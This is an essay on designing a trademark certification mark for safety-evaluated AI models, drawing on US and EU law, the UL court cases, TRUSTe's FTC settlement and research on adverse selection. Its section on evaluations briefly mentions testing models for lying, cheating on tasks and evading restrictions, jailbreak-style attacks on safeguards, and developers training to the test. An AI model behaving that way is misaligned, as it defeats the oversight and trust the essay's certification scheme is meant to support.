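# A certification mark for safety-evaluated AI models: could one stay credible without shutting out rivals?

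## What a certification mark is, and the two ways it can be captured

A certification mark is a registered sign that its owner lets other businesses use to show that their goods or services meet a stated standard. Examples include the UL mark on a plug and the Energy Star on a dishwasher. The case for a similar mark on AI models is that buyers have trouble checking developers' safety claims. A developer, the company or group that trains a model, may announce that it tested the model for safety and got good results. But a customer such as a hospital or bank has no access to the model's internals, no staff trained to attack it, and no way to learn which tests the developer ran but didn't report. A voluntary certification scheme could help such buyers if it were rigorous and independent enough, according to NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability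 by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Whether a scheme meets that condition depends largely on who owns the mark, who pays for the testing, and which developers can get it.

### The mark and its neighbours

Under the U.S. Code, a certification mark can be any word, name, symbol or device. Someone other than the owner must use it, or the owner must intend that someone will. It must also certify something about that user's goods or services, such as their origin, material, "quality, accuracy, or other characteristics". Having passed a safety evaluation would presumably count as one of the other characteristics.

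An ordinary trademark identifies where a product comes from. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guide *Certification mark applications* uses a dishwasher to show how a certification mark differs. The LG logo identifies the brand, and the Energy Star logo next to it means that the Environmental Protection Agency has certified the machine's energy efficiency. A collective mark indicates membership, whereas a certification mark is open to non-members. If the five largest AI developers formed an association and let only members display its logo, the logo would be a collective mark, however strict the conditions for joining.

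A published audit report contains far more information than a mark, but the reader has to work out whether the auditor ran the right tests and how serious the bad results were. A mark shows only that a model passed, which is convenient but hides how narrowly it passed. However, the owner of a mark can withdraw it. This matters for AI because, unlike a kettle, an AI product can change after it is tested, since the developer can replace the underlying model without renaming the product.

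A government licence is permission to sell at all, and NTIA describes licensing as certification that is mandatory before release. But a developer without a certification mark can still sell its model. That limits the damage when a certifier wrongly refuses to grant the mark, at least until big customers start to insist on it.

The obvious names for an AI certification mark would be hard to register. *Certification Mark Pitfalls* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) recounts how an association of veterinary technicians failed to register VETERINARY TECHNICIAN SPECIALIST because the words merely described the services. "Safe AI Model" would invite the same objection. An arbitrary name or a distinctive logo avoids this objection, but buyers must still be able to recognise the mark as someone else's verification rather than the seller's own claim.

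### Who does what

A full scheme has five roles. The standard-setter writes the requirements, and the developer applies for the mark. The evaluator tests the model, or audits the developer, against the requirements. The certifier owns the mark and decides whether the developer may display it. The accreditor checks whether certifiers and evaluators are competent and impartial. For example, the natural cosmetics label NATRUE (2026) explains in a joint statement with COSMOS, a similar label, that accreditation under ISO 17065 is meant to make all their certification bodies apply the standard in the same way. ISO 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products.

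One organisation can fill several of these roles, and it matters who hires the evaluator. According to the USPTO, an inspector who works for the certifier is only its agent and cannot own the mark. If the developer applying for the mark hires the evaluator instead, the certifier decides on evidence that the developer has paid for.

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. To measure capabilities, evaluators set tasks that could cause harm if misused, such as breaking into a computer network, and try to get the model's best performance, sometimes with its safeguards off. To study behaviour, they place the model in realistic situations and look for lying, cheating on tasks or attempts to get round restrictions. To test safeguards, they attack them and record how much time and skill it takes to make the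 model do what it should refuse. Each result applies only to one version of the model with particular tools and settings. If the model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found a way to bring it out. Testing also continues after release. In a comment that NTIA quotes, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warned that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts.

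### What American law asks of the owner

Under section 1064 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Cancellation of registration*, anyone who believes that a registration damages them may petition to cancel it. Four grounds apply only to certification marks and can be raised at any time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, may apply on the same grounds without paying the fee. Heavner (2013) points out in *Running Like Clockwork* that a business the owner sues for infringement can also raise them in its defence. The table applies each ground to an imaginary AI mark.

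| Ground for cancelling | What would break the rule | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The owner does not control the mark, or cannot legitimately control it | A certifier ignores developers who display the mark on models it never judged | A certifier polices the mark reasonably and misses some misuse |
| The owner produces or markets the goods or services that carry the mark | A developer owns the mark and puts it on its own model | A certifier sells developers advice or insurance |
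| The owner permits uses other than certifying | A certifier lets a developer adopt the mark as the name of its chatbot | A certifier advertises its own programme |
| The owner discriminately refuses someone who meets the standard | A certifier turns down a qualifying model because its maker competes with a sponsor | A certifier turns down a model that fails a needlessly narrow standard |

The ban on selling certified goods is meant to keep the mark's owner objective. As worded, it would still let a developer own a mark for AI models if the developer kept the mark off its own models. Trade associations can also own certification marks. The Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry, a membership body, owns SWISS and SWISS MADE for watches. Heavner notes that a company challenging those marks could not use the ban as a ground, because the Federation itself makes no watches.

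That company was Swiss Watch International, an American watchmaker, and its case shows the limits of the fourth ground. It asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the Patent and Trademark Office's tribunal, to cancel both marks. It argued, among other things, that the Federation's standard was wrong because a watch could be Swiss even if it was cased and given its final inspection elsewhere. The board ruled in 2012 that it had no power to judge the content of a standard, only whether the Federation applied it uniformly. There was also no evidence that the company had formally applied for certification or shown that its watches met the standard. An AI developer that considered a safety standard unfair likewise could not complain of discriminatory refusal until its model met the standard.

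Success would not help such a developer much either, because it wants to carry the mark and the only remedy under section 1064 is to cancel the mark's registration. The legal scholar Jeanne Fromer has argued more broadly that the law gives certifiers too much discretion in setting and enforcing standards.

### The European version

The EU certification mark has been available since 1 October 2017, as the law firm Fross Zelnick notes. Under the EU trade mark regulation (European Union, 2025, consolidated text), anyone may apply for one unless their business supplies goods or services of the kind certified. An AI model developer therefore could not own an EU certification mark for AI models, even if it kept the mark off its own products.

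The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) reads this condition broadly, as a duty of neutrality. According to Aranda Sales (2021), *EU certification marks EU collective marks*, a presentation from the office's legal department, the owner must have no business interest in the relevant market, and economic links to a supplier count against the owner even if the two are formally separate. EUIPO refused an applicant that wanted to certify valve repairs, but only repairs of its own valves, using its own spare parts and test equipment that it supplied. It would probably also refuse a cloud company that reserved its AI safety mark for models running on its own servers, and an association of frontier developers (those whose models are at or near the highest capability available) might have difficulty registering a mark too.

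The larger difference is in what applicants must file. An American applicant whose mark is already in use files a copy of its certification standards. An EU applicant has two months from filing to submit "regulations governing use", which must set out who may use the mark, which characteristics it certifies, how the certifying body tests them and supervises use, and what sanctions apply. Once EUIPO has published the application, anyone may ask to inspect the file. Amendments to the regulations take effect only when they appear in the register, so an owner cannot quietly relax its rules for a favoured client. The owner can lose the mark if it stops being neutral, takes no reasonable steps against misuse, or uses the mark in a way that misleads the public.

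These regulations can determine whether an application succeeds. Aranda Sales describes a mark for plants and flowers whose name suggested responsible production, but whose regulations allowed mixtures with as little as 70% certified flowers. EUIPO refused the mark as misleading, and its appeal board accepted it after the applicant removed the clause allowing mixtures. AI products raise the same problem, because a chatbot may send some questions to a certified model and others to an uncertified one.

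It is less clear how closely EUIPO examines the testing itself. *Regulations of Use (RoU)*, EUIPO's template for applicants, calls for a description clear enough to convince the office that the testing and supervision are adequate. But O’Neill (2024), in *Certification Marks and Green Labelling*, a presentation from the same office, says the office checks that the required information is there and does not evaluate whether the measures work. A registered EU mark for AI safety would thus come with a public description of its tests but no official finding that they were adequate.

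### What both sets of rules leave open

Neither system stops a certifier from charging the firms it judges. EUIPO's template treats fees as a normal part of the regulations, and it lets the owner use outside testers and check only random samples.

A certifier may also charge developers for advice on how to pass, since giving advice is not making or selling a model. Aranda Sales accepts that an owner may train users in its scheme, as long as the training is in a different economic field from the certified goods. One applicant that trained technicians and audited firms did break the neutrality rule, but that was because it wanted to certify training and auditing services.

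Much the same goes for insurance. A policy against harm from a certified model is not a model, so the American ban does not cover it. For the EU, the examples Aranda Sales gives of a business interest in the relevant market all involve owners who supply the certified goods or services, or something that users must buy to qualify, though one could argue that an insurer has such an interest too. An insurer that certifies models would have a reason to test carefully, because it pays when a model fails, and a reason to be lenient, because each new certificate may bring in a premium.

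Legislators can require more than trademark law does. An EU directive on green claims, which applies from 27 September 2026 according to the product certifier C2C Certified (2026), restricts the labels that traders may use to advertise sustainability. A legal guide from Travalyst (2024), a travel-industry coalition, reproduces the directive's conditions for private schemes. Schemes must be open to all willing and able traders on "transparent, fair, and non-discriminatory terms". Their owners must consult experts and stakeholders about the requirements. The body that monitors compliance must be independent of both the trader and the scheme's owner. O'Neill observes that trademark law requires neither the consultation nor a separate monitor. An AI safety mark may not count as a sustainability label, in which case its owner would take on these duties only by choice, unless another law imposed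 them.

### Laxity and exclusion

A certifier is captured when its decisions serve some of the firms it judges instead of the public that relies on the mark. This can happen in two opposite ways.

One form of capture is laxity, in which products that fail the standard receive or keep the mark. Suppose a certifier requires a model's safeguards to withstand two weeks of attack by skilled testers. The safeguards on its biggest client's model fail on the third day. The client blocks the specific prompts that worked, the certifier retests only those prompts, and the model receives the mark.

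Exclusion is the form of capture in which the certifier refuses products that meet a fair standard, or somebody writes the standard to keep them out. Suppose engineers from three established developers sit on the committee that drafts the requirements, and they require every applicant to produce two years of incident records from an earlier frontier model. A new company's first model passes every test, but the company gets no mark because it has no earlier model. The fourth American ground would probably not help the company, because on paper it does not meet the standard.

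Preventing one of these failures tends to make the other more likely. Longer and harder tests make laxity less likely, but they cost a start-up about as much as they cost a large company. NTIA records the same worry from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, which warned that mandatory certification or licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies. Expert judgement involves a similar trade-off. A certifier that may refuse a model because its evaluators find a result suspiciously clean can catch a developer that trained its model to the test, but it can also use that discretion to turn away a rival of its best client.

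The remedies for exclusion risk making the mark too lenient. Fixed, published criteria protect newcomers from arbitrary refusal, but they also show every developer exactly what to train for. Competition among certifiers lets rejected developers apply elsewhere, including those that deserved rejection. Even the American rule against discriminatory refusal may make a cautious certifier pass a model that meets the written standard but still worries its testers.

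The two failures also differ in who notices them. An excluded developer knows it has lost something and has good reason to complain. When a certifier is lax, the developer is content and the buyer knows nothing until something goes wrong, so complaints alone will tend to push a certifier towards leniency. Good records are one of the few remedies for both failures. According to Heavner, the Swiss watch federation won partly because of business records showing how it had treated the company that complained. An outside inspector could use the same kind of records to find models that had passed too easily.

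## The UL mark: what the law lets an owner police

UL, short for Underwriters Laboratories, writes safety standards for thousands of products, tests samples against them and owns the mark that manufacturers put on products that pass. Courts have twice closely examined how UL runs that mark. The first case, over plastic pipe fittings, arose when a client tried to get the mark's registration cancelled. The second, over butane canisters, arose when another client used the mark too early. The owner of an AI mark would face the same questions about how much checking it must do and which version of a product the mark covers.

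### Contract, samples and factory visits

A manufacturer first sends samples to UL. If they meet the standard, the product becomes eligible for listing, and the manufacturer usually signs a follow-up agreement. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trademark board, described the terms in *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc.* (1990). The manufacturer must order its UL labels through an authorised printer, run its own testing programme, and give UL's inspectors access to the factory and a place to test. If a test shows that a product falls short, the manufacturer must fix the problem or remove the mark.

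Inspectors who find a departure from the requirements issue a variation notice, and the manufacturer cannot ship the affected products until it has dealt with the problem. Inspectors may allow minor variations that do not affect safety. Inspectors may also remove the mark themselves.

In 1987 some 500 UL inspectors made about 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories, or roughly eleven per factory. UL issued over 9 billion labels that year, more than 20,000 for every inspection, so its inspectors could have examined only a tiny share of the goods. UL's registrations refer only to "representative samplings" of the goods, and under the contract the mark on each item is the manufacturer's own declaration that it complies.

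Sampling works differently for AI. An evaluator who has tested one copy of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, has in a sense tested every exact copy. But a developer can swap the model behind a hosted service overnight, or loosen its filters. The equivalent of a factory visit would be querying the live service without warning, or checking the developer's deployment records to see which version it has been running.

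### Midwest Plastic: reasonable control is enough

Midwest made PVC fittings and elbows for electrical conduit and had a follow-up agreement with UL. It petitioned to cancel two of UL's registrations, lost before the trademark board and appealed.

Midwest first argued that UL allowed the mark to be used for purposes other than certification. UL's president had testified that the mark was the manufacturer's declaration, not UL's, and Midwest concluded that UL was not certifying anything. The court replied that Midwest had confused the purpose of a mark with who applies it. The statute does not require owners themselves to test every product or attach the mark.

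Midwest also argued that UL had lost control of the mark. A professor at Case Western Reserve University had run impact tests on PVC products with the UL mark, and some elbows had failed. However, the tests did not account for the elbows' age or exposure to sunlight, both of which make PVC brittle, and Midwest conceded that UL's standard for elbows did not include an impact test. The board gave the results very little weight. Midwest also proved that a competitor, National Pipe Company, had put counterfeit UL marks on some of its conduit, but UL had responded by sending its own staff to inspect all of that company's conduit instead of a sample.

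The Federal Circuit upheld the board's decision. Congress had not defined "control", and the court reasoned that it could not mean absolute control, which would be impracticable if not impossible. An owner must monitor the firms that use its mark and take "reasonable steps, under all the circumstances of the case", to keep the public from being misled. Midwest bore the burden of proof. Heavner notes that challengers who allege inadequate control have generally failed, including one who accused the Tea Board of India of neglecting its DARJEELING mark.

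This rule is sensible for an owner with billions of labels in circulation, but it does little to prevent lax certification. A developer that wants to show that an AI certifier is careless might attack a rival's certified model, get it to explain something dangerous and file the transcript. The certifier could reply that the attack was invented after the evaluation, or that the standard never required resistance to such attacks. Either answer may be true, and either would probably save the registration.

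The challenger would have one advantage that Midwest lacked, at least if the model's weights are public. Unlike a physical product that can turn brittle in the sun, weights do not deteriorate, so anyone with the certifier's test materials could run the same test on the same file. A very different result would be hard to explain away.

The court left open whether it could cancel a registration for only one class of goods, which Midwest had requested as a fallback. Without that option, a board faced with a certifier that was careful with chatbots but not with coding agents would have to cancel the whole registration or leave it alone, and it might well hesitate to cancel.

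### ICCS: the same can with a new label

*ICCS USA Corporation v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2020) concerned 56,616 butane canisters that ICCS, the manufacturer's American affiliate, imported into the United States on 19 January 2017 with the UL mark on them. UL had certified the manufacturer's MEGA-1 canister in 2001. A contract allowed ICCS to sell that canister with its own label and the UL mark, provided that UL approved each ICCS model first. UL had approved one, US BUTANE, but the canisters in this shipment were labeled PREMIUM, a model ICCS had not asked UL to approve.

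It asked after the canisters had arrived, and on 8 February UL added the model to its public online directory. Customs demanded the shipment back anyway. ICCS returned 29,008 canisters, and Customs assessed damages of $41,412 for the other 27,608, or $1.50 each.

ICCS argued that PREMIUM was physically the same can as MEGA-1 and that late paperwork had harmed nobody. The Court of International Trade's *ICCS USA Corporation v. The United States* (2018) addresses this argument through ICCS's contract, which allowed a new model to differ from the certified one only in colour, trim, company name, product designation or other features that UL "deems to be superficial". UL had not yet made that judgment about PREMIUM when the canisters arrived, so the mark on them was counterfeit.

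UL's later approval did not fix this. Customs had offered to drop the case if UL would accept the use of its mark retroactively, but UL refused. It said a waiver would let other companies copy the mark knowing they could still save their goods if Customs caught them. The law firm Sterne Kessler said companies would have had a reason to use the mark first and seek permission later.

The result seems harsh, since nobody showed that the canisters differed from the ones UL had tested, and UL approved the model within three weeks. But the court had a practical point, because neither a customs officer nor a shopper could tell by looking at a canister whether it was a MEGA-1 with a different label. If importers had been free to decide that for themselves, UL would have had little chance of policing its mark.

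However, the court held only that this contract let UL decide whether a product with a new label is a different product. It did not hold that a new label makes a product different, so a certifier with looser contract terms might have lost.

### Which model does the mark cover?

If an AI certifier adopted UL's terms, it would list each model by name and version, and it alone would decide which differences are superficial. Like ICCS, a cloud company that resold a certified model under its own brand could not display the mark until the certifier had listed the new name, even though the weights are identical.

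Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, changes the model's weights. It can weaken the model's refusals even if the company only wanted better answers about tax law. Nobody could sensibly call the difference superficial before testing the fine-tuned model, and under *ICCS* the company's opinion would not count.

An update that keeps the old name is easier to overlook. The nearest precedent is a dispute over clock radios that the Federal Circuit discusses. The importer's contract with UL had listed a factory in China, but a revised version listed only one in Chicago. The importer kept bringing in radios from China with the UL mark. Customs seized them, and another appeals court upheld the seizure in 2000. UL had stopped inspecting the Chinese factory, so the mark was no longer backed by inspections. An AI contract could tie the mark to a particular set of weights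 and particular safety filters, as UL's contract tied it to a factory. A developer that changed either would lose the right to the mark, even if the product kept its name.

Prompts are the hardest case. Businesses that build on a model usually write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This prompt can change what the model does, by giving it a new role or telling it how to use a set of tools. A developer could still argue that the prompt is only a label on the can, since the weights stay the same, but a label does not alter how butane burns. A certifier could not approve the prompts of thousands of business customers one by one, so it would have to define a range of settings in advance and test hard at the edges of that range. The range might, for instance, allow any prompt as long as the filters stay on and the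 model cannot run code.

Companies may also want to put the mark on a whole application because the model inside it is certified. The Court of International Trade cites a case in which a court found the UL mark false on the boxes of complete computers because UL had certified only the power supplies inside. A medical chatbot that displays its underlying model's safety mark would risk the same finding unless the wording made clear that the mark applied only to the model.

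All this gives the certifier considerable discretion, which it could use to exclude firms. It could treat a large client's monthly updates as superficial but require full testing for a newcomer's. The American rule against discriminatory refusal also covers refusing to *continue* to certify, so the newcomer would have a case if records showed that the certifier had treated similar changes differently. Delay is harder to challenge, and even UL's twenty days or less for a gas canister would be a long wait for a developer that updates its model every month.

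### Misleading claims by people who hold the certificate

The offenders so far have been firms without approval, but in the Second Circuit's *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016), the mark's owner objected to an advertisement for someone who did hold the certificate. The owner, known as ISC2, certifies information security professionals who pass its exam as CISSPs. Security University, which ran preparatory courses for the exam, advertised one of its teachers as a "Master CISSP". He was a CISSP, but ISC2 had no master's grade. When ISC2 complained, the company's founder replied that the teacher was a master because the dictionary defines the word as a male teacher.

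The trial judge ruled for Security University, because no customer would have thought ISC2 was giving the classes. The appeals court said this was the wrong test. Certification marks generally don't identify who supplies a service, so confusion about the supplier can't be the only kind that matters. Customers might instead have believed that ISC2 had introduced a higher grade, or that it endorsed the course. The court sent the case back without finding infringement itself.

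It listed other ways to infringe a certification mark. People can claim a certificate they lack, and a competing certifier can adopt a confusingly similar mark. It is no defence that the goods are genuine. The trademark board had refused to register DARJEELING NOUVEAU for tea even though all the tea was certified Darjeeling. The list carries some weight because few cases about certification marks are reported, according to Dorsey's *How to Infringe a Certification Mark* (2016), a law firm's commentary.

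The ruling would help the owner of an AI mark act against exaggerated claims. If the mark has a single pass level, a developer that advertises "platinum" certification takes a legal risk, even if its model passed. The owner could also act against a cheaper certifier whose badge looked like the owner's.

But the owner can also use this power against people who are telling the truth. If a start-up says that its product runs on a certified model and the owner sues, judges in the Second Circuit must weigh whether the start-up needed to name the mark, used more of it than necessary, or suggested that the owner endorsed the product. They must also weigh the eight factors that the court applies to any trademark dispute. A sentence in the product's documentation would probably be safe, but a large logo on the home page probably would not. According to *Second Circuit Muddies The Trademark Nominative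 Use Doctrine*, on Eric Goldman's blog, people who refer to others' marks for useful reasons need a cheap and predictable way to win such cases, and the Second Circuit's decision makes it less likely that they will have one. A start-up that gets a threatening letter from a certifier may delete the statement rather than defend it in court.

### What a court can stop, and what it can't reach

*Keeping Promises* (Heavner and Segers, 2025) explains that US law gives the owner of a certification mark much the same remedies as any other trademark owner. Customs can seize imported goods that carry a counterfeit mark if the owner has recorded its registration with the agency. A court can award damages, issue an injunction, or order a seizure without warning the seller. These remedies developed largely around physical goods, and some suit AI better than others.

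| Remedy | Model that the developer hosts | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure at the border | No use, because no goods cross the border | No use, unless the file arrives inside a device that carries the mark |
| Surprise seizure by court order | Hard to justify, because taking servers would cut off innocent customers | Little use, because other copies remain |
| Injunction | Strong, because the developer can take the mark down within minutes | Binds the developer and known distributors, but not strangers with copies |
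| Damages | Useful against a firm with assets in the United States | Useful against such a firm, but not against an anonymous uploader |

A case about hoverboards is the closest to a false claim about a hosted model, because much of the offence took place on a website. Space Chariot claimed there that all its boards were UL certified, when UL had not certified any hoverboards. UL asked for a surprise seizure. The judge refused, partly because UL had no evidence that the company would hide the boards, but ordered Space Chariot to stop using the mark. The court later awarded UL $1 million.

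A certifier can also use an injunction to enforce the withdrawal of its mark. USA Halal, which certifies meat, revoked a producer's certificate after it failed to submit its monthly production reports. The producer removed the mark from its website but left it on its packaging. Before any trial, a court ordered the producer to stop using the mark and required USA Halal to post a $95,000 bond in case the order turned out to be wrong. USA Halal only had to show a real risk that the meat was not halal. An AI certifier could use the same argument against a developer that stopped filing incident reports, without showing that its model had become dangerous.

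Damages would worry a small company more than a large one. Someone who misuses a certification mark seldom takes customers from its owner, so owners find it hard to prove losses. They usually ask for statutory damages instead, which a court can award without such proof. For a counterfeit mark, these run from $1,000 to $200,000 per type of goods or services, and up to $2 million if the seller acted wilfully. One maker of butane canisters had to pay UL $500,000 on admitted sales of about $634,000. A frontier developer could easily pay the maximum, but publicly losing the mark would hurt it more if its customers cared about the mark.

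With downloadable weights, the owner would have to rely more on buyers to check what they download. UL's online directory let Customs see that PREMIUM was missing, and an AI certifier could publish a similar list with a digital fingerprint of each certified file, a short code computed from the file that in practice changes whenever the weights do. A hospital that downloaded a model could check the file against the list in minutes. With a hosted service, the hospital never sees the file and has to rely on the developer's word or the certifier's spot checks. The owner would also need to register the mark for both goods and services, which the USPTO classifies separately, because a downloaded file would probably count as goods and a hosted model as a service.

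### Could a group of developers own the mark?

The owner of an American certification mark may not make or sell the products that carry it, so a consortium of developers would have to choose its legal form carefully. If five developers applied as a partnership or joint venture, the USPTO would require them to name the partners or active members in the application, and each would have to explain how it was not selling certified models, which it could hardly do. An incorporated association that sold no models would have a much better chance.

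The statute's wording favours such an association. The ban applies to the registrant, and the U.S. Code lets a registrant advertise certified goods as long as it "does not itself produce, manufacture, or sell" them. The word "itself" suggests that the members' businesses don't count. In practice, the Swiss watchmakers' federation kept its marks, and Heavner expects the ban to cause few problems because most certifiers are trade organisations or testing laboratories.

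The main argument against this is that incorporation does little to give the association the objectivity the ban is meant to protect if developers pay for it, elect its board and draft its tests. The Swiss precedent is also weaker than it looks, since nobody in that case asked the board to treat the members' watches as the federation's own. A challenger could also argue that an association whose members can dismiss its director is not "able legitimately to exercise control" over those members' use of the mark.

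Judging only by the wording of the law, an incorporated association could probably own the mark in the United States, though Europe's neutrality rule would be a greater obstacle. The association could not run a shop for its members' models, because that would count as marketing them. It would face its hardest test when a model from its largest funder failed. If its rules let that funder block withdrawal of the mark, a challenger would have good evidence that the association did not control the mark.

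## TRUSTe: a website privacy seal whose owner skipped its yearly checks

TRUSTe certified the privacy practices of websites. Companies paid it fees to display its seal, some also sponsored it, and several had directors on its board. An association of AI developers that owned a safety mark would have much the same ties to the firms it judged.

### From non-profit to venture capital

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the CommerceNet consortium founded TRUSTe in 1997 as a non-profit. In its mission statement, TRUSTe (2007) called itself an "independent, unbiased trust entity". Its early licence fees ran from $249 to $4,999, depending on the applicant's revenue, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee*. TRUSTe helped each applicant write a privacy statement and then gave the applicant the seal.

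TRUSTe began with three seals that told visitors how a site handled their data, according to *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008), a critical review of such seals. TRUSTe soon replaced them with a single seal, reportedly because no site wanted to display the worst one. An AI certifier that awarded grades would face the same problem if developers could leave a low grade off their websites.

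The single seal also covered less than a visitor might assume. In 1999 the internet provider AOL passed members' details to telemarketers. TRUSTe took no action, saying its seal applied to aol.com but not to members.aol.com, where AOL sent people who wanted to join. That same year a music program from RealNetworks, another client, secretly reported what its users listened to. TRUSTe declined to investigate because the program was software, not a website. An AI mark that covered a developer's chatbot but not its coding agent could leave a similar gap.

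AOL was also one of TRUSTe's main sponsors. In 2006 it released the search histories of 650,000 users, many of whom were identifiable. TRUSTe made no public comment, and in 2007 it honoured AOL as one of its three most trusted companies for privacy. In 2008 TRUSTe criticised Google, which did not have the seal, in a press release for leaving a privacy link off its home page. Connolly took this as a sign of bias towards paying clients. That seems plausible, although nobody can tell how TRUSTe would have treated AOL without the sponsorship. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat offers firmer evidence that payment changes judgments.

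TRUSTe rarely withdrew its seal. A fact sheet from TRUSTe (2007) lists 2,490 participating websites, 3,257 complaints in a year and one company terminated from the program. The complaint total exaggerates the problem, since 635 complaints were about passwords and account access and only 13 came under "violated privacy policy".

Fran Maier, who joined TRUSTe in 2001 and ran it for most of the decade, told Xconomy how it changed from a non-profit to a for-profit company (*The VeriSign of Privacy?*, 2011). Licensing revenue had grown from $1 million to $5 million by 2006, but staff still did the work by hand and TRUSTe could not afford a serious engineering team. A rival start-up was proving to customers that its "Hacker Safe" certificate increased their sales. Maier wanted venture capital, and the board agreed only after she threatened to resign. Most clients told her they did not care about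 TRUSTe's non-profit status. In July 2008 TRUSTe became a for-profit company and raised $10 million. One investor, Accel, also owned part of Facebook, which carried the seal.

### The reviews that never took place

Under its published requirements, TRUSTe would recertify every client each year to catch changes in the site's privacy policy, ownership or business model. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2015), first announced in November 2014, alleges that TRUSTe skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

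Clients had to display a version of the seal that linked to a page on TRUSTe's website, which confirmed that the seal was valid and gave its dates. Even a visitor who clicked on it presumably could not tell that TRUSTe had missed a review. An AI certifier could avoid this by adding the date of its latest tests to its public list of certified models.

The FTC's other charge concerned TRUSTe's non-profit status. TRUSTe had required clients to say in their privacy policies that it was a non-profit. After it became a for-profit company, it kept recertifying clients that had not changed this wording, and some still had it in the autumn of 2013.

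TRUSTe began missing reviews two years before it became a for-profit company, so the switch cannot have caused the first ones. Even as a non-profit, it depended on fees from the companies it reviewed and had little money for staff. Making an AI certifier a non-profit would not remove either problem.

TRUSTe (2014) responded that the missed reviews involved clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of all the reviews due. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive as saying that over 90% of these clients had two-year contracts, and that TRUSTe therefore reviewed the vast majority every other year. This makes the lapse less serious than it seems from the raw number. But even a yearly review would be too slow for an AI model that its developer updates every month.

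The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) settled the case without TRUSTe admitting or denying the charges. The order forbids TRUSTe to misstate how or how often it reviews clients, or to misstate its corporate status and independence. It also bars TRUSTe from giving clients false wording to publish. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000 and, for ten years, file sworn reports on how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme. The order runs until at least March 2035.

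The payment was less than $200 per missed review, while TRUSTe's cheapest seal cost $500 in 2008. A coalition of consumer groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*.

The FTC challenged TRUSTe's claims about itself, not the quality of its standard or the conduct of any certified site. If TRUSTe had never promised yearly reviews, the main charge would have had no basis. An AI certifier that publishes a testing schedule therefore gives regulators a promise they can enforce, but certifiers may promise less to avoid such a case.

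*Privacy Certification Program Settles COPPA Violations with NYAG* reports that New York's attorney general later found TRUSTe had carried out yearly assessments of children's websites without scanning them for forbidden third-party tracking. In other cases, TRUSTe had detected such tracking but not told the client. The company replied in TrustArc's *A Children’s Privacy Certification Program for Protecting Kids’ Privacy* that the inquiry concerned a period before the FTC's order took effect.

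### Were certified sites any safer?

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared websites with and without a seal. The sample was about half a million of the most popular sites, according to a large US internet provider. Edelman judged them by ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested each site. The systems entered a new email address in every form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed any programs the site offered on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, security attacks, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

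| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without that seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Neither a site's popularity nor its type of web address explained the difference. A site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail than a static page, so Edelman also compared only sites that had them. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

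BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's scheme, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better than average, but with only three failures this could be luck. Its reviews were slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates by the time of the study. It closed the programme in July 2008, the same month TRUSTe became a for-profit company. Websites that found BBBOnLine too demanding could easily get a seal elsewhere. Connolly found privacy seals on sale for as little as $15.99 a year.

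### Why the wrong sites apply

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people its maker least wants, because they know something about themselves that others cannot see. The economist George Akerlof made the problem famous in 1970 with the example of used cars.

Suppose a seal costs $500 a year and the certifier approves everyone who pays. A famous shop would earn only an extra $100 from the seal, because customers already trust the shop. An honest but unknown shop would earn an extra $800. A site that secretly sells its visitors' email addresses would earn an extra $1,000, because many visitors would leave if it had no seal. The famous shop doesn't buy the seal, and the other two do.

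Raising the fee to $900 makes matters worse, because the honest newcomer drops out and only the dishonest site buys. Checking applicants works better. If the certifier keeps the fee at $500 but rejects dishonest applicants four times out of five, the dishonest site can expect to earn only $200 from applying, which is less than the fee, so it stays away. The honest newcomer still applies, as long as the checks rarely reject honest sites and cost it little.

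An AI mark would attract similar applicants. A start-up with a safe model and no reputation has good reason to apply, and so does a developer whose model has a deservedly bad reputation. High fees would keep out the start-up first.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to turn this into a test. Let T mean that a site is trustworthy, U that it is untrustworthy, and S that it has the seal. The chance that a site with the seal is trustworthy is

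P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S).

Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if P(T | S), the chance that a site with the seal is trustworthy, is greater than P(T), the chance before the visitor saw the seal. That requires P(S | T) to be greater than P(S). Since P(S) is the average of P(S | T) and P(S | U), weighted by how common the two kinds of site are, P(S | T) must be greater than P(S | U). In other words, trustworthy sites must have the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. In Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal, even though about 95% of the sites with the seal were trustworthy.

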